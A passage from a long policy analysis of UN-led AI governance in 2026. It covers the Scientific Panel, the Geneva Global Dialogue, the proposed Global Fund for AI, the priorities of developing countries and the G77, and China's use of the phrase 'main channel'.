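The Panel also describes dangers that mostly affect developing countries. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. Safeguards designed around Western habits may miss a scam in East Africa that uses a local language and mobile money. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a sentence about intravenous insecticides. A tester who speaks Tigrinya could find such a mistake without any expertise in bioweapons.

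To build that sort of capacity, the Panel suggests national and regional AI safety institutes and lending technical staff to regulators. It also calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and frontier AI companies, alongside existing venues, so the UN's own scientists treat national institutes and a UN forum as compatible.

The Panel's report overlaps heavily with the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads. The Panel cites that report for several of its main claims about safety, so the two reviews are not really independent. The Panel's contribution lies more in its material on languages, children's rights and development, and in the fact that the Assembly appointed the people who wrote the report.

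The report will also become outdated quickly. According to the Panel, top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. An annual report is too infrequent to track changes this fast, so the short briefs may matter more.

### Two days in Geneva

El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE reports more than 3,000 participants, including 163 national delegations, over 60 ministers and people from more than 1,000 other organisations. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports 4,200 from more than 170. By any of these counts, far more countries were represented at the Dialogue than at any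 meeting of the institutes.

Being heard was harder, because the programme listed in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* set aside three and a half hours for the main speeches by governments. Split equally among all 163 delegations, that would have been about 77 seconds each. The four thematic discussions gave countries more opportunity to speak, but they ran two at a time. The session on safe and trustworthy AI was held at the same time as the one on human rights, so a country that could afford to send only one person had to choose between them. That delegate could have watched the other session later on UN Web TV, but without being able to speak in it.

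Accredited companies, universities and civil society groups could attend, but nobody could come as a private individual. Straight after the Dialogue, the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies and human rights groups, held a discussion with an Indian university centre. Participants wanted to know more about who shapes the agenda and how the organisers use submissions. They also asked what it would take to include affected communities beyond "symbolic participation".

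The co-chairs later published their summary. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, lists the four areas where they saw views converging:

- AI can do a great deal for development if countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit, so closing them will take investment and cooperation.
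- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

In describing these areas, the UN office does not mention testing AI models for safety, or say who should test, what a developer should do before release, or who should see the results. Guterres had opened the meeting with priorities that included safety and red lines, according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. Red lines are not among the areas of convergence either.

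Capacity-building, which the governments had put first in their written submissions, did much better and appears throughout the first two areas. If the list is a fair guide, developing countries' governments were heard in Geneva, probably more clearly than the non-governmental groups, most of which had put safety first.

Delegates may still have discussed testing, even though it is missing from the list of convergences. Such a list leaves out whatever they disagreed about, and safety had a three-hour session. The co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, so it doesn't commit any government.

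### The "Dialogue of Dialogues"

The closing session was titled "Dialogue of Dialogues". Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the idea as a proposal to connect existing AI governance efforts under the UN without creating a global regulator. A UN AI Dialogue Partnerships Hub would help governments and others with shared interests find each other and work together.

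Much of the work would happen in small coalitions. Some countries might pool computing power to depend less on American and Chinese companies. Others might join with researchers and AI companies to agree on how to label AI-generated images or detect deepfakes, and offer the result to everyone else. This is close to the "network of networks" that Kerry and colleagues recommend, except that the networks would meet at the UN.

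In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested a first target of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. As Chatham House explains it, countries would agree on common terms, comparable categories of risk, consistent paperwork, compatible ways of reporting incidents, and methods for testing AI in several languages. A small company in Ghana could then show once that its product met a set of requirements, instead of paying for a new certificate in each market.

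The list is good because a government can start on most of it without American or Chinese permission. Testing in several languages and reporting incidents would also fill gaps that the institutes have left. A country that helped write the common terms would have changed an outcome, though a modest one.

Chatham House admits that the approach can't constrain the United States or China, and that careless handling could add to the fragmentation it is meant to reduce. Its comparison of the idea to the UN-backed climate panel, ICAO and the WHO seems too generous, because those bodies have permanent staff, budgets and mandates from governments. The Dialogue of Dialogues so far consists of a conference session, a planned hub and some sensible suggestions. The approach should be judged by whether any coalition produces something that countries outside it choose to use.

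### Following the money

AI capacity-building, the subject governments favour most, is also expensive. In July 2025 the Secretary-General delivered the report on financing it that the Compact had requested (UN, 2025). According to the report, 59 percent of member states had no national AI strategy in 2024, including 84 percent of the least developed countries.

The report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" at tier 0 to "AI developers" at tier 4. A tier 0 country typically has unreliable electricity and internet connections, few usable data sets, hardly any specialists, and no realistic prospect of private investment. The Secretary-General proposed a Global Fund for AI to give each of these countries a minimum of computing power, data, skills and models, along with a national strategy and a part in international work. With initial funding of $1 billion to $3 billion, the fund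 could bring a group of countries up to tier 1 in two to four years. Those countries could then make better use of loans from development banks.

This is a tiny sum by the industry's standards. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, five American technology companies were making capital investments at a rate of about $650 billion a year in early 2026, or more than $3 billion every two days.

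African leaders and their partners also announced a $60 billion fund in 2025, and the EU announced €200 billion of investment. But the UN notes that several announcements came with no clear source of funds, and that most of the money is for particular countries or regions. Even if the African fund reached the whole continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

The Secretary-General's ideas for raising money for the fund are inventive but not very convincing. One is for big technology companies to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion that way would require $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $10 trillion at the lower. His inspiration is the charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. But passengers have to pay that charge, while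 technology companies could stop donating if their profits fell. Other options include bonds backed by donors' future payments, and cancelling a country's debts if it spends the money on AI capacity.

Companies could also give computing time or training instead of cash. The report suggests that they offer such help cheaply and in return gain access to new markets and skilled workers. This might be a fair deal for a country with no computing power, but it also gives companies customers who find it hard to leave. McNeil (2026) argues that the UN's vision entrenches the concentration its own Panel warns about. A fund that buys foreign computing power carries this risk, because it would help people use AI while making their government more dependent on the suppliers.

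Safety gets little attention in the plan. The minimum for a tier 0 country includes the conditions for safe experiments with AI, and officials would learn enough to write rules and join international talks. The minimum doesn't include anyone to test models. A national AI centre, which the report recommends, could test them if the fund paid for the staff.

The fund seems to have attracted no public pledges so far. In its July 2026 report, the Panel still described it as a proposal by the Secretary-General, and that month the UN was still talking about plans to support funding mechanisms. Yet the UN's tracking page lists only one milestone for the financing commitment, the delivery of the Secretary-General's report, and labels it "Completed". The label is accurate because governments had committed only to asking for options.

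Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, gave the Panel money or in-kind support, and its secretariat writes that the Panel couldn't have done its job without them. The donors don't appear to have influenced the findings, but three rich countries and a foundation are a narrow funding base for a body meant to belong to everyone.

### How far the inclusion goes

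The Compact has succeeded in getting countries to attend. It drew 163 delegations, far more than any other forum on AI governance, and most of those countries had no other regular place to discuss the subject with the companies and governments that dominate it.

Developing countries' governments have also been heard, though briefly, but their influence is harder to judge. They defended the Compact against Russia's amendment, secured a co-chair on the Panel and at each Dialogue, and made capacity-building the main theme in Geneva. This affected how the UN discusses AI, but there is no sign yet that it has affected what a company tests before releasing a model or what an institute tells governments outside the Network. The Compact has no power over companies or the states where they are based, and it would need some to change either practice.

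The gains are even smaller. Any government can read the Panel's report for free, which is of some use to a ministry with no AI specialists. UN agencies offer training and help with national strategies, but much of that work began before the Compact.

Two years is arguably too soon to judge the Panel and the Dialogue, which have had one report and one meeting, but the short time is a weaker excuse for the fund. The Secretary-General's model is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, called for a fund of that kind in April 2001, and it was running by the following January. Governments moved fast because millions of people were dying and rich countries, led by the United States, were ready to pay, and neither condition holds for the AI fund.

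### New York in 2027 and the next Secretary-General

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. Nearly every member state has a permanent mission there, so small countries should find it easier to attend than a meeting in Geneva. Civil society groups may find it harder, because many of their members will need visas from the United States, the only large country that opposes the process.

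The co-chairs of that meeting must get governments to agree on common understandings. If the United States takes part, it could hold out for understandings that are close to meaningless. The others could agree on more without it, but American companies would then have little reason to care. Costa Rica's technical list may be the best material available, since governments could agree to it without accepting a global regulator. For example, an understanding that governments should report serious AI incidents in a common format would be more useful than another statement on the importance of cooperation.

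The results will go to a high-level review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Governments may decide there whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms. Supporters of a stronger UN role could try to restore what negotiators removed in 2025, while opponents could try to let both bodies fade. Ministers will also have an alternative forum in 2027, when Switzerland hosts the next AI summit in Geneva.

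By then the UN will have a new Secretary-General. Guterres has championed the Panel, the Dialogue and the fund, and his term ends on 31 December 2026. Chatham House points out that his successor can't abolish the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created it, but could give it a low priority. That could badly damage the Dialogue, which has no budget of its own and depends on staff whom the Secretary-General can reassign. The successor will probably also draw up the next list of Panel members, since the present terms end in February 2029. The fund is the most vulnerable of the three because it is still only a proposal, and a new Secretary-General could stop asking for the money.

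## What developing countries ask for and where they differ

The proposed AI fund would pay for what developing countries' governments want most. At the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, Uruguay's delegation spoke for the G77 and China. It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on it. The Group of 77 (2026) made four requests:

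- make capacity-building permanent, and extend it from short training courses to universities, research centres, regulators and public administration, along with the transfer of technology
- put the Secretary-General's voluntary financing options into practice
- use the Dialogue to arrange partnerships and technical help as well as discussion
- get the Scientific Panel, the Dialogue and the UN's agencies to work together more closely

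None of these would limit what an AI company can do. The group didn't ask for a treaty, inspectors or outside tests of models before release, and it didn't mention the Global Fund by name. The G77 has both rich and poor members, and this may have been the most they could all agree on.

In the group's long statement, Uruguay's delegate gave safety three sentences near the end. The group recognised the importance of safe and trustworthy AI, listed human oversight and accountability among the essentials, and said countries would need "concrete support" to put such principles into practice. The delegate did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The group cited the Scientific Panel's new report on how few countries have computing power and expertise, but left out the Panel's warning that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

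A joint statement, like the co-chairs' summary, leaves out disagreements, so it is poor evidence of what any one government fears but better evidence of the group's priorities. The group said it would judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries got knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. It did not include safer models in that list.

The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) is blunter. The Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries based in Geneva, wants governments to set up the Global Fund, treat the data used to train AI as a "sovereign resource", and make the transfer of technology compulsory. Compulsory transfer has little chance, since much of the technology belongs to American companies and Washington is unlikely to force them to hand it over. Unlike the G77,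 the Centre also asked for developing countries to have a part in setting "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks". It says these countries lack, among other things, the ability to test and verify AI systems.

Two months earlier, the South Centre had published a policy brief by Aishwarya Narayanan, a trade policy analyst in New Delhi, and Danish, a programme officer at the Centre. They argue that summits, UN bodies and clubs such as the G7 have overlapping agendas and sometimes contradictory approaches, and that developing countries' priorities get lost among so many forums. They want the Panel and the Dialogue to coordinate this work. They would also like a developing country to host the third Dialogue, because Geneva and New York are expensive to reach and visas are a problem. They want organisers to set aside money for poorer delegations.

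The complaint about the workload is fair, since a ministry with three AI specialists can't follow ten processes. Yet in July a group of mostly developing countries joined China in founding another forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Governments that dislike fragmentation still seem to think each new body is worth joining.

### Is development a rival to safety?

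Safety and development compete for summit sessions and officials' time. An official who spends a week on bioweapons tests can't spend it on rural internet. But for AI that people already use, both aims need mostly the same skills. Someone who can find out whether a health chatbot gives bad advice in Hausa is useful to a safety regulator and also to a ministry that wants the chatbot to work.

The G77 holds that development must come first, because a country without regulators or engineers can't apply safety principles, even if it sincerely endorses them. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that safety has to arrive at the same time as development, because African governments and their donors are rushing to use AI for development. Countries face risks from AI before they become rich. Power cuts can take a diagnostic tool offline while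 it is in use, and criminals in Ghana use deepfakes to pose as relatives in mobile money scams.

Developing countries' interests are less clear-cut on frontier risks. Testing whether a model helps with bioweapons doesn't build clinics or schools in the country that pays for it, and a finance minister in a poor country could sensibly leave it to Britain and the United States. She would still have an interest in the testing being done properly, since a pathogen would spread across borders and her country's hospitals would cope worse than theirs.

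The conflict is sharpest over open-source AI. The South Centre wants open models so that countries can adapt them to local languages and avoid depending on one supplier. But users can remove the safeguards from such a model, and its developer can't recall it. Segun and colleagues worry about armed groups such as Boko Haram and al-Shabaab using open tools for propaganda, and cite an archive of more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated material from terrorists and violent extremists worldwide. The case for openness is strong for models used for translation or crop advice, but it would be weak for a model that gave real help with a pathogen, and developing countries would be among those harmed.

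### Whom sovereignty protects

The G77 wants AI governance to proceed with "full respect for national sovereignty" and for "policy space", meaning each government's freedom to choose its own policies. Weak states have good reasons to ask for this, because a government that can't run its own systems has to trust whoever runs them. Segun and colleagues cite a 2020 report that accused China of spying on the African Union's headquarters through Huawei cameras, which China denied. They are also wary of American suppliers, citing a $1 billion digital project in Kenya that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced in 2024.

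The same paper gives examples of governments that people need protection from. Nigeria's government sought access to Twitter's internal systems to delete posts. Police in Uganda said facial recognition had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists there fear it will be used against the opposition. Activists in Zimbabwe have similar fears about cameras in Bulawayo. Each of these governments could describe its conduct as an exercise of sovereignty.

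A country's claim to control its data can protect different people, depending on whom it restrains. A rule that stops a foreign company from taking hospital records without permission protects patients, while one that lets the health ministry sell the same records and keeps outsiders from finding out protects the ministry. The South Centre's "sovereign resource" could mean either, because the Centre speaks of countries controlling their data without saying what the people whose data it is may refuse.

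Segun and colleagues would base AI safety on human rights and give affected communities a part in decisions. The G77, by contrast, wants member states to stay "at the centre of this process", and had already asked in January for a strong intergovernmental focus, according to the South Centre brief. Its statement mentions accountability and international law but proposes no way for citizens to complain about their own government's AI.

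Sovereignty also limits what the UN could do for these countries. An agency able to inspect American laboratories would presumably also want to inspect Chinese, Indian and Brazilian ones. The White House's Michael Kratsios appealed to sovereignty when he rejected global governance, and G77 governments that make the same appeal will find it hard to object to his.

### What a country needs before a seat matters

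A delegate from Malawi, for example, can improve a draft international test for harmful medical advice only if somebody at home has tried it, found that it misses dangerous answers in Chichewa, and written down why. Her ministry also has to know what it wants and pay for her to attend more than one meeting. Her objection will carry more weight if her government can refuse to buy a product that fails the test.

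Researchers for the Global Index on Responsible AI, which Segun and colleagues use, found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, by the government or anyone else, in only 11 of the 41 African countries they covered. The data end in November 2023, so the count misses later work such as South Africa's draft policy framework of 2024. African governments can also build on existing laws, since 36 of the continent's 54 countries have data protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime.

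Computing power is much harder to obtain. Africa hosts less than 1 percent of the world's supercomputers, which makes it hard for anyone there to run large automated tests of frontier models. According to the South Centre brief, building a data centre in Asia and the Pacific costs $5 million to $6 million per megawatt at the lower end, and African projects can cost 10 to 20 percent more than the global average. In New Delhi, Guterres asked for $3 billion for the Global Fund. At $5 million per megawatt, the full amount would build 600 megawatts of data centre capacity, with nothing left for training people or paying for electricity.

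That money would go much further if spent on people. A dozen specialists who can test a product, read a technical standard and advise the officials who buy software would cost a tiny fraction of what a data centre costs. The Malawian delegate lacks specialists like these. The G77 asks for both kinds of capacity together. If donors offer only part of the money, which seems likely, governments will have to choose between the two, and data centres attract more publicity.

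### Six members of the G77

The countries in the table all belong to the G77, but they have made different choices about joining other groups. BRICS is a group of 11 emerging economies that includes China and Russia. BRICS (2025) lists Nigeria as a partner country. The WAICO column uses the list of 37 members as of August in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

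| Country | BRICS | WAICO | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Member | Founder | No |
| Ethiopia | Member | Founder | No |
| India | Member | No | No |
| Kenya | No | Founder | Member |
| Nigeria | Partner | No | No |
| South Africa | Member | Founder | No |

Membership says little about what a government wants from AI, and on that they differ as well.

### The African Union and a continental institute

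The African Union's member states agreed on a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. It is non-binding guidance, though Okolo and Raji think it could lead to a binding regional agreement. EU law sorts AI systems by how risky they are. The African Union instead sorted risks by the kind of harm:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies
- system-level risks, such as bias and misuse of data
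- structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI
- risks to African values, such as disinformation and the loss of local knowledge

Safety in the narrower sense is the eleventh of 15 areas for action in the African Union's strategy. The Union calls for technical standards, new regulatory tools for "advanced and complex" systems, a yearly conference on AI safety and security, and an expert group on peace and security, whose members it has since appointed. Segun and colleagues welcome these steps but find little in the strategy on technical measures, such as ways of detecting disinformation.

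The most developed African proposal on AI safety is a paper by 25 researchers and practitioners, including Sumaya Nur Adan. It proposes an African AI Safety Institute that would test models built on the continent, study risks there, help national regulators, argue for African priorities abroad, and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. The paper also proposes public education, a yearly African Union forum, and an early warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages.

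The proposal for the institute is sensible but lacks detail. Segun and colleagues look to companies and non-profits for funding, but they don't give a budget or a host country, or explain how the institute would get access to unreleased models. The forum might help with access, because they want it to negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states, and companies might be more willing to listen to a whole continent than to a small country like Lesotho.

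I am perhaps more worried about the politics of the early warning system than the engineering. It would monitor social media, messaging and radio for deepfakes and organised disinformation, so that journalists, communities and the authorities could act quickly.

Some of the governments that would receive the system's warnings are ones the paper criticises for surveillance. Whoever runs the system would need to be independent of those governments, and the paper does not propose a way to ensure this.

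Its treatment of loss of control is also weak. The section under that heading discusses drones, mercenaries and armed groups capturing military technology, and hardly mentions AI systems escaping their developers' control. African researchers may reasonably think others are already working on that problem. Orembo (2026), who serves on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, raises a more basic disagreement in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. Guterres had told the Geneva meeting that safety travels with the technology once countries align their tests. Orembo objects that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is.

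### India and the change from safety to impact

India used its turn as host of the AI summits to shift their focus away from safety. It organised the New Delhi meeting of February 2026 around "people, planet and progress", with working groups on topics such as skills, inclusion, science and access to AI resources. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, counts 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley summit's declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's.

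At least 87 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted. The word "risk" doesn't appear in it, and "voluntary" appears ten times. A word count is a crude measure, but the text is consistent with it. In the section on "secure and trusted AI", governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures".

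Developing countries alone do not explain the removal of the word "safety". India's own working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", and it proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of tools for testing AI in developing countries. The declaration instead has a Trusted AI Commons, which sounds like the same thing under another name. The United States had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier, and Davison (2026), in *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*, reports that Kratsios complained in New Delhi that a focus on safety "inhibits a competitive ecosystem". Removing "safety" probably made it easier for the Americans to sign.

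The summit did produce one promise that bears directly on safety in poorer countries. Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, agreed to strengthen the testing of their models in underrepresented languages and cultures. They also agreed to publish anonymised information on how people use their products. The promise is voluntary and the companies will do the tests themselves, but it goes beyond anything the Network has asked of them.

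India's interests differ from those of a typical developing country. It has its own AI companies, and the summit brought announcements of more than $200 billion in investment. The government plans to have 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, by the end of 2026. Supporters describe India's approach as a "third way" between American enthusiasm for innovation and European regulation. Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance and co-wrote the African safety paper, told Davison that the approach starts from the problems people most want to solve. It also suits the government, which hopes to attract companies it might otherwise have to restrain.

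### Brazil and the BRICS statement

Brazil had taken a different position as host of the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. The leaders issued a separate statement on AI that called for global governance "with the United Nations at its core", according to MLex's *BRICS leaders call for global efforts for AI governance at Rio summit* (2025). They wanted that governance to "mitigate potential risks and address the needs of all countries", as quoted in TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* (2025). *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025) reports that they also supported open-source development and the sharing of technology and knowledge.

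India signed up to this. Seven months later, its own summit's declaration did not mention the United Nations, although one UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development, endorsed it. India may have seen no need to repeat itself, since the organisers of the Global Dialogue held a consultation alongside the summit. But the United States would have been unlikely to sign a text with the UN at its core, and India seems to have cared more about getting that signature.

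Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was also more hostile to the industry. D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* quotes his warning that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires". His complaint is about who owns AI, so more access to the owners' products wouldn't resolve it. The African Union's concern with disinformation is closer to Lula's view than India's agenda is.

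### Ethiopia, a least developed country

Ethiopia is one of the largest of the UN's least developed countries, which have low incomes, poor health and education, and fragile economies. It belongs to BRICS, endorsed the New Delhi declaration and sent its innovation minister, Belete Molla, to Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement. The ministry said that membership reflects the country's growing commitment to AI and strengthens its partnerships abroad (Addamah 2026, *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member*), so it apparently had no particular danger in mind.

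However, Ethiopia has experienced more AI-related harm than most countries. Segun and colleagues write that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech made ethnic conflict worse during the war in Tigray, and that Meta's moderation systems failed to flag violent content. Better tools in Tigrinya and Oromo might have helped. But the federal government was fighting in that war and could have used any tools it controlled against its opponents, so building only the state's capacity would not have solved the problem.

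Staffing is a further difficulty for smaller countries. Lesotho, also a least developed country and a founder of WAICO, has about two million people. It can sign almost any agreement, but it would struggle to send someone who knows the subject to every meeting that follows.

### Kenya's many seats

Kenya is the only developing country in the Network and also a founder of WAICO. Its officials have explained most of their choices without describing them as taking sides. When the Network first met in 2024, Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, argued that the safe use of AI requires a strong international ecosystem, according to Kenya Daily Monitor's *Kenya Leads Africa's Participation in The International AI Safety Network Launch* (2024). A month later he launched a guide for Kenyan diplomats. Its aims include technological independence, a role for Kenya in the AI value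 chain, and diplomats who know enough about AI to negotiate, according to Kenya Daily Monitor's *Amb. Philip Thigo Leads Kenya's AI Diplomacy with New Governance Playbook* (2024).

At the UN, Kenya's technology minister, William Kabogo, supported voluntary financing for capacity-building, and Kenya offered to host a regional centre of excellence (Citizen Digital, *Kenya takes centre stage in shaping Africa’s AI future*). Thigo summarised the aim as "moving from being merely a user to a creator of technology" (Orwongo, 2026, *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*). The government doesn't seem to have published its reasons for joining WAICO, but capacity-building is that organisation's first priority, so joining is consistent with Kenya's other positions.

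Kenya also deals with companies directly. Thigo met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Silicon Valley and spoke of "a different model for working with frontier AI companies", according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation*. In September 2026 the government and Anthropic signed a joint declaration on responsible AI and research. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, notes that the company had named Kenya in a report on threats days earlier.

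The Kenyan government's safety agenda is mostly about children. In July 2026 it joined Spain, France and the EU in a coalition to protect children from AI-related harm, and promised to support the detection of AI-generated abuse material, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya joins Spain, EU and France in push to protect children*. By September it was working on a declaration on AI safety with countries including Australia and Britain, as Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports. Protecting children is quite different from the Network's work on measuring frontier models, but voters, donors and companies can all agree on it.

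The Network offers knowledge of testing, the UN offers a vote, WAICO offers training and technology, and Anthropic has the models. A country that can't build frontier AI has little to gain from turning any of them down. The risk is that some of them will eventually object to its working with the others. Given the American testing center's stated aims in the Network, its officials might become more careful about what they share with a member of a Chinese-led organisation.

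Kenya's best claim to have changed an outcome comes from the UN Environment Assembly, which is outside all these bodies. Orwongo reports that in December 2025 Kenya led governments there to adopt the first global resolution on AI and the environment. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Russia forced the removal of references to AI's use of water and energy, so two of Kenya's fellow G77 members, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, helped to weaken the text. Orwongo also credits Kenya with leading the talks on the Global Digital Compact alongside Sweden, but it was Zambia that led them with Sweden.

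Kenya's domestic institutions are less impressive than its diplomacy. It was the only African country where the Global Index found safety activity both inside and outside government, as well as in policy documents. But the main document was a digital plan that called for another plan to be written. According to Segun and colleagues, no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute in 2025, so Kenya belonged to a network of institutes without having its own. Much of the work also seems to depend on Thigo, who served on the UN's advisory body, led the delegation to the Network's first meeting and handled the talks with Anthropic.

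A small team that could test models in Swahili would give Kenya something to offer in each of these forums. The team could build on the AI centre at JKUAT, a public university near Nairobi. The centre joined a UN-supported training network in July 2026.

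## What China means by the UN as the main channel

China, like Kenya, works through several forums, but while Kenya avoids ranking them, Chinese officials regularly call the UN the "main channel" for global AI governance. Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026) reports that a Chinese ambassador did so in April 2026 at an event on AI and energy in Vienna.

The phrase "main channel" is older than China's AI diplomacy. Chinese climate negotiators have long used it for the UN's climate convention, meaning that smaller groups could add to the UN talks but shouldn't replace them. None of China's main policy documents on AI from 2023 to 2026 defines the phrase, so readers have to infer its meaning from how officials use it and what they leave out.

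### From an institution to a channel

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) was China's first major statement on AI governance. President Xi Jinping announced it in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI", but the phrase "main channel" doesn't appear. This wording commits China only to supporting discussions and leaves the institution's powers open. Still, it is the closest China comes in any of these documents to proposing a UN agency for AI. Within a week of the announcement, China's ambassador had sent the initiative to the Secretary-General, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

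The phrase is also missing from the resolution that China steered through the UN General Assembly in July 2024. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN, but only in "international development cooperation". More than 140 countries sponsored the text and the United States supported it, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China may have accepted narrower wording to get that support.

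The resolution, which did not cover military AI, made a practical contribution. Governments called for more finance, training and joint research centres for developing countries, and asked the Secretary-General to report on the problems those countries face. They also encouraged technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", so no company would have to share its technology.

Days later China hosted its annual World AI Conference, where it had more control over the wording. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) supports "the role of the United Nations as the main channel". The same passage encourages companies, research institutes, social organisations and individuals to play "their due roles".

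Foreign minister Wang Yi sounded stricter at the UN that September, saying the world has "only one system and one set of rules", with the UN at its core. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN* contains a translation of his speech and the full text of the capacity-building plan he announced. In the plan, China supports creating common frameworks for assessing AI risks "under the framework of the U.N."

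By July 2025 the idea of discussing a new UN institution had disappeared. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) uses "main channel" in the eleventh of its 13 points, which is about carrying out the Global Digital Compact. There, China connects the phrase with helping developing countries and building a "multilateral global digital governance system". It also backs the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which governments had already promised. That month China also proposed WAICO, a new institution outside the UN.

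Two months later, China made the phrase "main channel" part of a larger argument about who should run the world's institutions. At the launch of the Global Dialogue, vice foreign minister Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, listed five principles: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and "real actions". He took them from Xi's new Global Governance Initiative, which covers subjects from trade to outer space. Ma placed "main channel" under multilateralism and added the aim of "gradually building" a global framework and a set of standards with broad support.

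China's white paper of June 2026, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, uses the same Chinese term, *zhu qudao* ("main channel"), for the UN's role in AI and in cyberspace and digital governance (People's Daily, 2026). The English version (State Council Information Office, 2026) has "central role" for AI and "main channel" for cyberspace and digital governance. For outer space, the English again has "central role", but the Chinese has "main platform". The translators evidently thought these phrases were close enough to swap, so it would be unwise to infer much about the UN's role in each field from small differences in the English.

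Ambassador Jia Guide used the phrase again in Geneva in July 2026, at a session on the gap in AI between countries (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). At the end of that month, Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador in New York, called the UN "the main channel and the main platform" in a briefing (China Daily, 2026).

### First among several

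The most careful definition is in a footnote to *The United Nations as the "Main Channel" for Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Jiang and Jiang, 2026), by two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. They present it as their own reading of what diplomats have said and what the UN does. They write that a main channel brings scattered efforts together, aligns norms and provides public guarantees, while others cooperate and take part. It does not have exclusive control. It has less regulatory authority than a body in command, but a broader role than a technical coordinator.

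Jiang and Jiang consider the UN irreplaceable for three jobs: forging a minimum consensus, keeping different bodies' work consistent, and making sure that developing countries can take part. They also give examples of how UN norms spread without anyone enforcing them. Colombia's Constitutional Court cited UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI when it ruled on judges' use of chatbots, and Tanzania drew on the same text for its national AI strategy. Nearly a hundred countries have completed, started or signed up for UNESCO's assessment of how ready they are for AI.

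China also works on AI outside the UN, so by "main" it does not mean "only". It attends the AI summits, works through BRICS, and in the 2025 plan supports a role for the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, neither of which is part of the UN. When Wang spoke of "one system", he was objecting to governments that make their own values the only test. He didn't ask anyone to close a forum, though the phrase can sound like a claim that nothing else should exist.

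China calls the UN the main channel, but it does not say in any of these documents that a group of states needs a UN mandate before it acts on AI, and WAICO's founders simply signed their own convention. Chinese officials do like to have the UN's approval. They quote UN resolutions and present WAICO as a complement to the UN's work.

The remaining reading of "main channel" is that the UN comes first among several channels. China seems to mean that governments should agree on common principles and organise help for developing countries at the UN first, with other bodies working alongside, while each state keeps authority over its own companies. The point about companies follows from whom China expects to do the testing and is not in the footnote.

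### Who would test the models

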